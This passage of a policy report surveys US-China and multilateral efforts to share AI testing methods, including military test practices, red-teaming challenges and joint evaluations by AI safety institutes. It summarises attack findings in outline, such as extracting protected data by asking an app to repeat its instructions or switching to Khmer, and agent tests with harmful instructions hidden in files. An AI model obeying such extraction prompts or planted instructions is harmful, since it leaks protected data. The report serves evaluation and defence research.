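The group then turned to test and evaluation, the military term for checking that equipment works as intended. Armed forces have decades of experience testing hardware and ordinary software, but Shanahan argues that AI is different enough to need its own discussion. One difference is that some AI systems keep learning after deployment and may behave in ways that nobody tested, according to the CNAS summary of the white paper on testing.

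Acceptable error rates caused the sharpest dispute. The anonymous official remembers a Chinese official saying something like "we need a 75% safety level". The Americans asked whether a 25% risk of an accident was acceptable to him. He asked in reply what the harm would be, "one dead American?" He may have been joking, but the exchange was contentious.

The 25% figure means little unless we know what it is a percentage of. If it applies to each flight, ten flights carry a 94% chance of at least one accident (1 − 0.75^10). But commanders might reasonably accept a weapon that fails a quarter of deliberately extreme laboratory tests. Real requirements would have to be much stricter than 75% per use. To keep the chance of any accident in 1,000 uses below 10%, the risk per use can be no more than about 1 in 9,500. To show this with 95% confidence by trials alone, testers would need about 28,000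 uses without an accident. No air force could run that many trials with real aircraft, so any serious discussion of error rates also has to cover how far to trust simulations.

### What the 22 practices settle

The white paper of December 2024 deals with some of these problems. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (testing, evaluation, verification and validation) is an undated, longer version of the white paper's 22 practices. It says that testing plans should specify how much simulation to use, how realistic it must be and how testers will check it against reality. If a military system includes generative AI, errors in weapon control and critical decision support must stay within "negligible limits". The experts gave no number and left testers to specify the limits.

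Several other practices go beyond the general advice in most joint statements:

- Red teams should attack the assumptions behind a system's design and deployment, as well as look for faults in the software.
- Testers should repeat their work before each move to a different operational environment.
- They should check whether human operators can really supervise the system under operational conditions.
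- States should consider publishing how they decide how rigorous a test must be and how they grade possible accidents.

The last practice asks governments to reveal procedures rather than scores, which fits the analyses of what rivals can share safely.

The anonymous official thought the guidelines on accident investigation could be especially practical. China would probably not let the US National Transportation Safety Board examine a Chinese weapons accident, and the United States would probably refuse Chinese investigators too. The group therefore looked for standards that would let each country trust the other's investigation of its own accidents. A rival would want to know that investigators will find the cause and that the weapon will stay out of service until its owner has fixed the problem.

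The longer text lists what such standards might cover: which incidents need an investigation and whether the investigation stays within one country, how investigators handle classified information, how the owner repairs the fault, and how much the owner discloses. It leaves these questions open and recommends only that governments and international agencies consider setting standards. The list is still more specific than a promise to investigate accidents, because a government that signed up would have to take a position on each question.

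DefenseScoop does not say who convened the Thailand meeting, but INHR is the most likely candidate. INHR publishes the full white paper, which was in progress when the Americans went to Thailand hoping to finalise their proposed test standards. The Thailand group planned to discuss AI and chemical and biological weapons next, and INHR added biosecurity to its series that year. CNAS, which summarised the white paper, also seems to have been involved, since CNAS (2024) lists the DefenseScoop article among its press coverage.

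The earlier code of conduct is probably the draft from the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, whose consultation tried to move experts away from their public positions. If so, the participants wrote down limits on weapons before they discussed how to test whether a weapon stays within those limits.

### Memos and war games at Brookings and Tsinghua

Participants in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue have published more about the dialogue itself but less about testing. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dialogue had held 14 rounds by June 2026, two more than Li's essay gives. It grew out of a session on AI at a Tsinghua security forum in July 2019, after which Brookings suggested a bilateral series.

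Several participants explained their methods at the Brookings webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Chris Meserole helped start the dialogue at Brookings and now directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. He says the two sides circulated memos before the early rounds, and he found the ones describing how AI can fail most useful.

Like Sheehan, Meserole worries that a country will cut corners if it believes its rival is neglecting safety. Once the other side's experts have described the failures in writing, it is harder to argue that they don't understand the technology. He says the memos helped his team counter arguments for deploying military AI too early, though he gives no example of a decision that changed. A memo shows only what its writers know, and the officers who buy and use weapons may know much less.

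The dialogue's scenarios began as short hypotheticals. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs war-gaming at the Hoover Institution, designed many of them to get people away from their scripts. The first set included AI and nuclear weapons. Participants later moved on to games, in which Americans and Chinese played on the same team when they met in person. Schneider never says which country caused the accident in a scenario, so that both sides can discuss it as a shared danger.

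The two sides took turns writing scenarios, and Schneider found it revealing when their choices differed, because each had picked the dangers that worried it most. In a dialogue on testing, each side could similarly list the three failures it would test for first, and the delegates could start with those that appeared on only one list.

Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, says the games helped him see how AI could give commanders faster and better information but also create uncertainty that leads to escalation. He also points to talks on cyberspace, where countries agreed on norms of behaviour but accused each other of breaking them because nobody could verify compliance. He thinks AI safety offers more common ground because it is more technical.

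Tsinghua CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026), which covers four China-Europe dialogues held with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, describes similar exercises. In one, a military decision-support system mistakes a civilian ship for a threat. The experts discussed gaps in the system's training data and the lack of common procedures for communicating after an incident. Engineers could test part of this scenario directly by showing the system fishing boats in fog or at night.

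### Two glossaries that sound like one

Participants describe the two parallel glossaries as a main achievement, and often speak of them as one shared text. Tsinghua CISS's *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (2024) says that the Chinese side proposed 64 terms and the American side 42, and that 25 had achieved "joint interpretation". Brookings says that for the first six terms, the teams compared definitions their governments' agencies had already published and did not try to agree on common ones. "Joint interpretation" therefore probably means that both sides explained a term, not that they agreed on its meaning.

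Comparing definitions is still useful. Dong Ting of Tsinghua, who worked on the glossary, says the discussion of "meaningful human control" was mainly meant to map how the two countries' technical traditions and security cultures affect their understanding of AI. Knowing about such differences helps a tester more than a vague compromise would. If one side says a human is in control when they can veto an attack, and the other requires a human to approve it first, the two definitions need different tests.

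Agreeing on a shared glossary is slow work. Xiao Qian is encouraged by the nuclear powers' joint glossary of 2022, which she says took ten years of difficult discussion. AI terms change much faster than nuclear ones. In February 2025 the two sides proposed 20 terms about AI risk and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

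The same meeting included people with more direct knowledge of testing. Tsinghua CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025) reports that Tucker Hamilton, a former chief of AI test and operations for the US Air Force, co-chaired the session on terms. Michael Sellitto, a policy director at Anthropic, chaired one on sorting AI risks into levels. In Dubai that November, delegates practised responding to inconsistent behaviour by AI systems, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). In February 2026 they discussed what "loss of control" means and how alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) might prevent it, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026). These readouts list the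 subjects discussed but include no test methods or findings.

### What the delegates think they achieved

Xiao told the webinar that she personally believed the dialogue had met its original aims of opening a channel and building understanding and trust among the experts. She said political tension had limited its progress and new sanctions had made the talks harder. In the 2026 podcast, R. David Edelman claims less about trust, saying that the two countries keep talking out of mutual interest and that the dialogue helps each side understand where the other and the technology are heading. His colleague Ryan Hass says some meetings seem to produce no progress before a later one moves ahead quickly.

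Most of these speakers were assessing their own project. Edelman is a fellow at Brookings, and Hass, who interviewed him, directs its China centre. Colin Kahl, the head of the American delegation, and Andrew Forrest, the dialogue's funder, opened the webinar. Forrest credited a "common glossary" with helping to bring about the two presidents' agreement on nuclear weapons, although the American glossary had come out only three months earlier.

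Other remarks suggest that the dialogue has not gone far into testing. Xiao writes in a 2026 essay that Track 2 talks have covered loss of control, cyber threats, biology, terminology and confidence-building. She lists joint discussion of evaluation and safety testing among possible next steps for the two countries. The delegates may have discussed tests informally, but Xiao would have had good reason to mention any lengthy discussion.

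In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Melanie Sisson proposes ways to rank the causes of an AI-related military crisis, and three fellow delegates respond. Kahl suggests that the two countries exchange principles for testing military AI and document their processes, but not their code. He also wants a common list of failure types. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua suggests a log that sorts errors by type and impact, and regular reports on decisions that differed sharply from what operators expected.

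The two ideas are compatible, but Sun's would be riskier to share. A common format for error logs reveals little, while a completed log could show an enemy how to fool a weapon. Sun does not say that countries should exchange the entries. Kahl warns that the openness needed to build confidence can create security weaknesses and fears of espionage.

### Western companies in Geneva

Western AI developers also met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023, as the Financial Times revealed the following January. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere sent scientists and policy experts, while the Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and other state institutions. The Virginia Star's *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy* (2024) identifies the organiser as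 the Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that usually works on the Middle East and North Africa. The group told the White House and British and Chinese officials about the meetings beforehand. DailyAI reports that ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not attend, and that Google DeepMind was briefed but did not take part.

In news summaries of the meetings, participants said they discussed the dangers of AI and encouraged spending on safety research. One argued that international standards for safety and alignment would be impossible without agreement among the people in the room. None of the summaries mentions an evaluation method, a red-team result or a threshold.

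A negotiator said that later meetings would focus on scientific and technical proposals for making AI systems meet each society's legal and cultural standards. That would require some testing of behaviour, but the two countries could not judge replies by all the same criteria, since a reply that is acceptable in one may be illegal in the other. The absence of leading Chinese companies would also have limited any exchange about testing commercial products. Reports of the meetings do not mention testing methods, but this is weak evidence that nobody discussed them, because the companies had good reasons to keep details private and reporters were mainly interested in the secret meetings themselves.

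### Which format suits which part of a test

The military group used several formats in turn. Drafting exposed differences in vocabulary, role-play showed why detailed procedures were necessary, and further drafting turned the procedures into guidelines. The comparison below is a judgement based on the participants' accounts, since no organiser has tested the formats against each other.

| Format | Vocabulary | Procedures | Results |
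|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting on paper | Best | Good, once delegates know what problem to solve | Risky, because written results are easy to pass on |
| Scenario exercise | Useful for exposing misunderstandings | Best for finding missing steps | Invented results only |
| Technical briefing | Useful if the speaker gives examples | Best for explaining how to run a test | Published or approved results |
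| Briefing officials before and after | Little use | Useful for finding out what governments might accept | Useful for deciding what delegates may disclose |

Written drafts work well for definitions because delegates can compare the exact words and take them home to colleagues, but they are less good at revealing omissions. A draft rule that the owner must investigate an accident looks complete until a participant in a simulation asks who holds the data recorder. China-US Focus argues that unofficial talks work best when they concentrate on practice, and that simulations are especially valuable.

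Games are a poor way to learn how often a system fails, because the designer decides in advance that it will fail. Measuring how often it fails requires running the system, as some workshops do. Participants say least about technical briefings, which are probably the most direct way to explain a test procedure. At a briefing, a speaker can walk through an old, published test, and listeners can ask why the testers chose a particular comparison group or scoring rule.

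Briefing officials, as the Americans did at the Pentagon before the Thailand session, lets them point out which results are secret and which ideas have no chance of acceptance. It is less clear whom to brief about tests of commercial models. Asia Society lists at least nine American agencies and offices with some role in frontier AI and finds that none is clearly responsible for model evaluation. The China-Europe experts would go further and invite officials to attend as observers. That could help ideas reach policy sooner, but delegates might speak less freely in front of officials from their own ministries.

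### Where practice departs from the organisers' guide

Guest and colleagues wrote their guide in October 2023, drawing on earlier scientific dialogues, the literature on Track 2 and their own knowledge of AI governance. They had little experience of AI safety dialogues themselves. They recommend the Chatham House Rule, and perhaps also leaving participants who would face trouble at home off the public list, with a note that the list is incomplete. Tsinghua's interim report, for example, names 17 people and adds that a few important members prefer to remain anonymous. Guest and colleagues do not think organisers could or should hide attendance from governments.

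They also recommend considering a readout, partly to show each country that experts in the other take the dangers seriously. A readout can also list questions for further research. This would be useful for testing because delegates could publish a disagreement about method without publishing any results. Brookings and Tsinghua kept quiet for the first few years, and Meserole thinks this helped build trust. But it also means outsiders cannot tell whether those early rounds discussed tests.

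The guide recommends choosing participants who follow the meeting's rules, are willing to look beyond official positions and have contacts in the organisations they hope to influence. Most should have a technical background. If the full group gets stuck, organisers can hand the question to a few specialists. The guide gives the example of Track 2 talks between India and Pakistan, where submariners might get past a deadlock because of their shared experience. Two red teamers might similarly agree on how to record a failed attack even if the diplomats had not yet agreed on the meeting's purpose.

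Some of the advice conflicts. Guest and colleagues want technical discussion because it encourages people to solve problems together, but they also suggest rules against sharing technical specifics that could help others build more powerful AI. An organiser could resolve this by agreeing with delegates beforehand which layers of a test they may discuss.

The guide also advises against dwelling on military uses of AI, because that encourages people to think about winning. Both of the best-documented dialogues dwelt on them anyway, and one produced the most detailed agreed text on testing. Guest and colleagues were mainly concerned with civilian AI escaping human control, and their advice may still be right for that subject, but with weapons both sides already have a strong reason to prevent accidents.

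### Spies, silences and missing testers

The anonymous American's relaxed view of Chinese intelligence-gathering makes sense for what delegates intend to say, but not for slips, such as a remark that reveals how capable an unreleased model is. Meserole credits dinners and side conversations with building trust, but a facilitator can hardly enforce rules about technical detail there. Both sides also gather information. The anonymous official describes telling old government colleagues about the talks over a beer, which a Chinese security officer could easily regard as intelligence-gathering. He hopes the Chinese participants do the same.

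Delegates also differ in how freely they can speak. Tsinghua CISS, for example, says it does research for Chinese ministries, including the foreign ministry. At the webinar, someone asked how the two militaries' approaches to AI compare. Nobody answered at first, and then Schneider said that no one in the dialogue could speak directly for either military. She added that the US government had published policies on military AI, while the Americans were still waiting for comparable documents from China.

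Invented countries are one response to this problem, because a delegate can criticise Blue-Land's testing without criticising an employer. The Chinese side has also shown some signs of independence. Lu said publicly that current methods would not lead to artificial general intelligence, and Xiao pointed out that other Chinese scientists strongly disagree. That was a fairly safe subject, however, so their remarks are little evidence of whether either of them could describe a failed weapons test.

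The shortage of working testers is harder to dismiss. Of the 17 Chinese team members named in 2024, only one, the head of a human-computer interaction laboratory, held a clearly technical post, and none listed a job at an AI developer. Hamilton and Sellitto have since brought in relevant experience from the American side. The organisers seem to have noticed the gap. In May 2026 Xiao invited an Alibaba researcher onto her podcast, and Tsinghua CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust* (2026) shows a segment on what industry's first-hand experience can add.

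Adding specialists may not be enough. The Americans brought technical experts to the first official AI talks in 2024 (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), but the meeting made no meaningful progress. Hass calls it "shambolic" and blames poor diplomatic preparation, which left the two sides with different ideas of the agenda. Professional testers would probably contribute more to a group that has already agreed on its terms and questions, as the military dialogue had by the time it reached Thailand.

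## Workshops and joint exercises where testing is practised

People at international meetings on AI testing usually describe their tests to each other and very rarely run one. This matters because two teams can agree on every point in conversation and still get different scores from the same model, and they discover this only when both run the test. No published account of the US-China dialogues describes delegates testing a system together. Governments organised the joint exercises that have published results, although Chinese experts took part in two of them.

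### A closed workshop on methods

On 3 December 2024, Concordia AI and the AI Verify Foundation, a Singaporean non-profit that develops open tools for testing AI, held a closed workshop in Singapore. More than 20 technical and policy specialists from over six countries met to work towards international agreement on safety testing. Concordia AI published a readout under the Chatham House Rule.

Participants first presented how different jurisdictions test AI, then split into small groups. They compared three tools: benchmarks (fixed or customizable sets of test questions), red teaming by people, and red teaming by an AI agent. They thought testing organisations would benefit a lot from sharing which tool works best for which risk.

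The problems found probably vary a good deal with the testing method. A benchmark gives every model the same questions, so the results are easy to compare, but it finds only the problems that somebody thought to write a question about. Human testers can follow up a surprising reply, but they are slow and each searches differently. An AI agent can try thousands of attacks overnight but may keep repeating familiar kinds.

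Some participants proposed early-warning systems with coordinated red-team exercises and shared environments for testing models. Another idea was to jointly write open test suites that regulators could use to apply laws such as the EU's AI Act. Participants also wanted clear thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. They thought formal testing standards might be premature and preferred to let different approaches develop first.

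That order is reasonable, but somebody then has to compare the approaches by running them on the same models. The readout gives no host, date or budget for a shared environment and records no test at the workshop.

### Forums in Shanghai, New York and Seoul

Concordia AI also runs a public forum at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. According to Concordia AI, testing was one of the forum's four topics in July 2024. The Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum of 19 July 2026 drew more than 20 experts and policymakers, according to People's Daily Online's *AIセキュリティガバナンスの成果が上海で発表* (2026). The speakers included Yoshua Bengio, Zhou Bowen and Xue Lan. Concordia AI lists the speakers' main subjects as open-weight models, self-improving AI and global governance.

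The sessions covered risk monitoring, emergency responses to escaping agents, and risk management, according to Dainik Hawk's *शांगहाई में एआई सिक्योरिटी गवर्नेंस की कई उपलब्धियां जारी हुईं* (2026). The organisers released five pieces of work, including technical tools, tiered standards and an emergency-response plan. Foreign evaluators can compare their own results with those on Concordia AI's monitoring platform, but Concordia AI had run those tests beforehand.

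A closed dialogue the evening before dealt more directly with methods. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, organised it for more than 70 people, including visitors from Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from foreign embassies. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, reports that Andrew Yao presented his team's work on benchmarks and automated evaluation. A researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a "maturity model" for AI safety. Participants then discussed evaluation methods and whether countries could recognise each other's standards.

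All the named presenters worked at Chinese institutions, so information here moved from east to west, the reverse of the usual direction Labenz described. The visitors may have described their own methods in the discussion. The organisers do not mention anyone trying out a benchmark in their account of the event.

Similar gatherings elsewhere were also mainly discussion. At AI Safety Connect's meeting during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, Chris Meserole described how the Frontier Model Forum consults its member companies to identify thresholds of unacceptable risk. Wan Sie Lee of Singapore's media authority and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua both wanted to find partners for outside review of research, according to Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*. FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) drew nearly 200 people from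 laboratories, universities and governments in July 2026, and many of the talks returned to the need for reliable measurement. At such events, testers can learn who is working on a problem, but a one-day programme for 200 people leaves no time to find out why two laboratories disagree.

### Nine countries test the same four models

In November 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit, invited 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology to Singapore to look for cultural stereotypes in AI models. The experts came from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). In December, another 308 people from seven countries took part online.

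IMDA is a government agency, but most of its national partners were universities, research institutes or companies. The Chinese partner was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The University of Tokyo (2024) reports that Japan's group of six came from universities, a national research centre, an industry association and the government's AI safety institute.

The participants began with online workshops, where each national group chose the three kinds of bias that worried it most. Malaysia and Singapore both chose race, religion and socio-economic status. South Korea added physical appearance to the list of categories, and India added caste, which an American team writing a bias test would probably not have thought of.

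In Singapore, the experts tried to get biased replies from the models, once in English and once in their own language. The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya and AI Singapore's SEA-LION. Each country tested three of the four. The models had codenames so that a company's reputation would not influence anyone. Any three of the four include Claude or Llama, so the Chinese group must have tested at least one American company's model.

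The testers had to behave like ordinary users rather than attackers. They flagged replies they considered biased, and trained annotators decided which flags to accept. The annotators accepted 1,335 of 2,209 flagged replies (60%) from the in-person testing and 1,887 of 3,104 (61%) from the online testing. Flattering questions, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people, worked especially well at drawing out biased replies.

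About 86% of the successful attempts in Singapore took only one prompt. This is partly because the organisers rewarded single prompts in the scoring so that they could later turn them into a benchmark.

Prompts in regional languages produced 69.4% of the successes and English prompts 30.6%. IMDA sees this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, though it notes that the testers' fluency also affected the result. The shares also depend on how many prompts the testers tried in each language. If they tried about 2.3 times as many in regional languages as in English, the success rate was the same in both.

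IMDA repeated the challenge in 2026, this time on data leaks. More than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tried to make simulated apps reveal protected data, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). Concordia AI was the Chinese partner, Google was one of two supporting developers, and the French and South Korean safety institutes sent observers.

Each app protected a secret "flag", and a tester succeeded by extracting it. The results were much less open to dispute than those of the bias test, because anyone could check whether a flag was correct. Simple tricks often worked, such as asking an app to repeat its starting instructions word for word. Sometimes a prompt failed once and worked the next time, so a tester who tried it only once could have wrongly concluded that the app was secure.

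IMDA staff told GovInsider, in *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, that safeguards that seem robust in English can fail unnoticed when users switch languages. In one example, extracting the data took more than an hour and 58 techniques in English, but only one simple question in Khmer.

Chinese organisations took part in both years, which shows that Chinese and foreign testers can work on the same systems. But the exercises dealt with bias and data leaks, which are fairly safe subjects. A challenge to extract instructions for a pathogen would raise all the problems described in the leak analyses.

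### The official joint tests

Governments compare tests through their own group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which they set up in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, as the UK government announced.

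China is not a member, and no Chinese institution participates in the joint tests. CnAISDA may be the most natural partner, but *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes it as mainly a platform for international engagement, not a body that tests models.

The Network has published three joint exercises. The last had two separate parts, on fraud and data leaks and on cyberattacks.

| Exercise | Models | Languages | Tasks | What affected the scores |
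|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, autumn 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 14, in one of three benchmarks | School maths, reading, multilingual questions | Reading of answers, length limits, prompts |
| Harmful requests | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | 10 | About 700 prompts per language | Translation, local law, AI grader |
| Agents: fraud and data leaks | Two unnamed models | 9 | 156 per language | Translation of software tools, AI graders, ambiguous tasks |
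| Agents: cyberattacks | Two unnamed open models | Not compared | 119 hacking exercises | Choice of benchmark, faulty test environments |

In the pilot, American, British and Singaporean teams gave Llama the same set of grade-school maths problems. All three showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Llama scored 96.4% in the American team's test and 94.8% in the British team's, but only 89.9% in the Singaporean team's.

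The teams met every week and recorded their settings. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, they exchanged code and output logs and traced the gap to two differences between their programs: how they extracted the final answer from the model's text, and how much text they allowed the model. After the correction, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, although the model had not changed.

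The teams also ran a reading test in which some questions have no answer. Britain scored 73.3, Singapore 77.5 and the United States 82.7. This time the gap came from the prompts and not from a mistake, as the Americans had spent longer improving theirs and had asked the model to reason. The margins of error were only 0.4 points for Britain and 0.3 for the United States, far smaller than the gap between their scores. These margins cover chance variation but not the effect of choosing another prompt, so a government that saw only one of the scores would trust it too much.

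*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested two models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 translated prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards. Human annotators judged 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, but on privacy both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

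An AI model also graded the replies. It disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of the Japanese replies and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. Often the disputed reply began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, someone who had a named person's hair asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The AI grader accepted the reply because of its warnings, but the human annotator thought its detail encouraged the user. Most languages scored within 10 to 15% of English, so a grader that is wrong this often could hide a real difference between languages or create a false one.

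Even a good translation can change what a prompt tests. Canadian annotators judged the Cantonese replies by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt, about T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, was meant to test whether a model would help violate copyright. Helping would not have violated copyright in Canada, because the poem has been out of copyright there since 2016.

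Australia ran an independent test in Mandarin. Without China, the Network can still find Mandarin speakers, but it is less likely to notice when a prompt makes no sense under mainland Chinese law.

The exercise on fraud and data leaks gave agents tools such as simulated email and file search. An agent passed if, for example, it refused a malicious request or ignored a harmful instruction hidden in a file. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the two models passed 46% of the tasks on average and the other 23%. Two AI graders disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language, which was more often than in the earlier exercise.

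The teams also had to translate parts of the software. If they translated a person's name in the task but not in the tool, the agent searched for somebody who did not exist. Such failures can make an agent look safer than it is. One model scored eight points higher on sensitive information in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian team suspects it was worse at following harmful instructions in Farsi. The team expects safety in Farsi to decline as models get better at the language.

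In the cyberattack exercise, teams from Britain, the EU and Australia ran two models on two sets of hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each, and varied one setting at a time. The choice of task set had by far the largest effect on the success rate. Small changes to the prompt and the removal of single tools made no significant difference. When the amount of text a model could process was doubled from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short chunks of text), the models solved almost no additional tasks. More randomness in the replies worsened one model's performance, though the analysis and the summary differ on which one.

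Repeated attempts mattered more. On the easier set, each model had mixed results on about half the exercises (49% for one model and 57% for the other), solving them on some attempts but not on others. The number of attempts allowed can therefore change a real score as much as it did in the invented example at the start.

Some failures had little to do with the models, but the score sheet does not distinguish them from failures caused by a lack of hacking skill. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one exercise, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", and this alone caused four of ten attempts to fail.

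Two members, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and the Korea AI Safety Institute (2026), have since run their own follow-up test of whether agents expose sensitive data during ordinary use, with no attacker involved. They had noticed this problem in the larger exercise.

### What the institutes agreed and left open

In February 2026 the Network published eight points of agreement, and several of them reflect problems from its joint tests. In UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members say that evaluators should:

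- set a clear objective before they start;
- describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test;
- decide whether they want a model's best performance or its typical performance;
- check for faults, for example by reading transcripts;
- report each evaluation separately, including the elicitation;
- explain the main findings in words that non-specialists understand;
- take steps to make the results valid, and state how uncertain they are;
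- consider different languages and cultures.

The US standards agency announced the list as well, in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

The members did not agree on whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the tested ability could cause harm. They also left open what to test first when money is short, how flexible report templates should be, how to test a whole AI system instead of only the model inside it, and how much evaluators should tell each other about their methods. Most members are close partners and still did not settle how much to share, so it is not surprising that rivals find this hard.

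Three institutes proposed answers in July 2026, when the Network met in Seoul. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Canadian institute favours being as open as possible about aims and methods, but withholding details of successful attacks on safeguards and test data on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Guest and Williams made a similar distinction for talks between rivals. The French institute advises evaluators to start with tests that need few resources and to work out beforehand which result would change a decision. The Singaporean institute wrote about testing whole systems in realistic conditions.

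At the same time, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). One of the document's rules would have helped the three teams with the reading test. Under this rule, evaluators comparing models should always score the replies in the same way, but they may use different prompts for each model to find out the best it can do.

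The document covers only existing automated tests of models. It leaves out red teaming, agent tests, tests of a model's tendencies, and trials that measure how much a model helps people. Checking the IDAIS red lines on self-copying and weapons requires these kinds of test. So far, even countries that work together closely have written joint guidance only for the easier part of testing.

### What Inspect and Moonshot pass on

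Evaluators can learn a lot from each other without meeting, because much of a test is software. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has used Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation has a similar tool called Project Moonshot. Both are open to everyone and include many public benchmarks. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level*, the UK institute hopes open tools will help create a large pool of independent evaluators, similar to accounting auditors.

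A test's code contains the exact prompt, the number of attempts, the length limit and the rule for scoring replies, while a written report may mention only "standard prompts". Singapore put the test questions and measures from the ten-language exercise on Moonshot, so a Chinese laboratory can run the same test without joining the Network.

The Network's own teams benefit in the same way. In the cyberattack exercise, they used code from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation for one of the two exercise sets, although the United States did not take part.

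But code does not show why its authors chose ten attempts or a particular scoring rule, so a new user may keep a setting that suits a different question. Sharing code also spreads its mistakes. If two laboratories download the exercise with the wrong file name, both will find that models often fail it, and their agreement will look like confirmation. They are more likely to notice the error if they run the test on two separate platforms, as the three institutes did with Moonshot and Inspect in 2024.

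### Why some differences appear only in a joint test

Conversation works best for questions that have no technically correct answer, such as which harms to look for and which replies count as harmful. India's experts could explain why a bias test needs a category for caste, which the organisers would not have learned from a scoring program. Shared software is better for sharing exact procedures, because people forget settings or leave out those that seem too obvious to mention.

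Joint testing reveals differences that neither side knows about. The Singaporean team did not know that its program handled answers differently, so it could not have warned its partners. A team may likewise not know that its grader is too lenient in one language, or that a tool fails after translation. An experienced tester might suspect such problems, but usually has to see someone else's result to know where to look.

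An unofficial US-China dialogue could repeat the pilot quite cheaply. An American and a Chinese university could each run a school maths test on the same open-weight model, then exchange scores, code and logs. Using an open-weight model would keep both countries' best systems out of the exercise, and fixed, simple instructions would avoid most of the risk of revealing elicitation methods.

If the two sides could not agree even on school maths, they would know it was too early to compare more dangerous abilities. Agreement on maths would not show that they could compare cyberattack tests, where the Network found many more sources of error.

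Secrecy therefore probably does not prevent such an exercise. Engineers from the three institutes worked on the pilot in October and November 2024, whereas most dialogues last a few days and involve mainly policy experts. Organisers would have to recruit people who write test code and pay them to keep working between meetings.

Singapore would be an obvious host, since it already works with both groups. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) describes the challenge, which included Chinese testers, as supporting the Network's testing. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists Wan Sie Lee, who contributed to the Network's tests on languages and agents, on its steering committee alongside five senior figures from Chinese institutions. Lessons from the Network's tests could easily reach Chinese evaluators through such contacts,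 but there is no published example of a particular method that did.

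## Historical cases of rivals exchanging test and measurement methods

The AI dialogues have not published a joint test, but nuclear scientists from rival countries have taken measurements together. In the 1980s American and Soviet scientists recorded explosions at each other's nuclear test sites, and their work contributed to a ratified treaty. In the 1990s American and Chinese laboratories demonstrated nuclear security equipment in Beijing, but the exchanges ended in a spy scandal.

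The Pugwash conferences began in 1957 with a meeting of about thirty scientists in Nova Scotia. According to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*, such meetings helped prepare the 1963 treaty that banned all nuclear tests except underground ones. Their exact contribution is hard to establish because such groups can influence governments indirectly as well as directly (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018).

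### Seismic stations in Kazakhstan and Nevada

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, but the United States did not ratify the treaty for 16 years. American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit and argued that nobody could check compliance well enough. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield, or energy, from the waves it sends through the ground, and they disagreed about how to convert waves from Soviet tests into kilotons.

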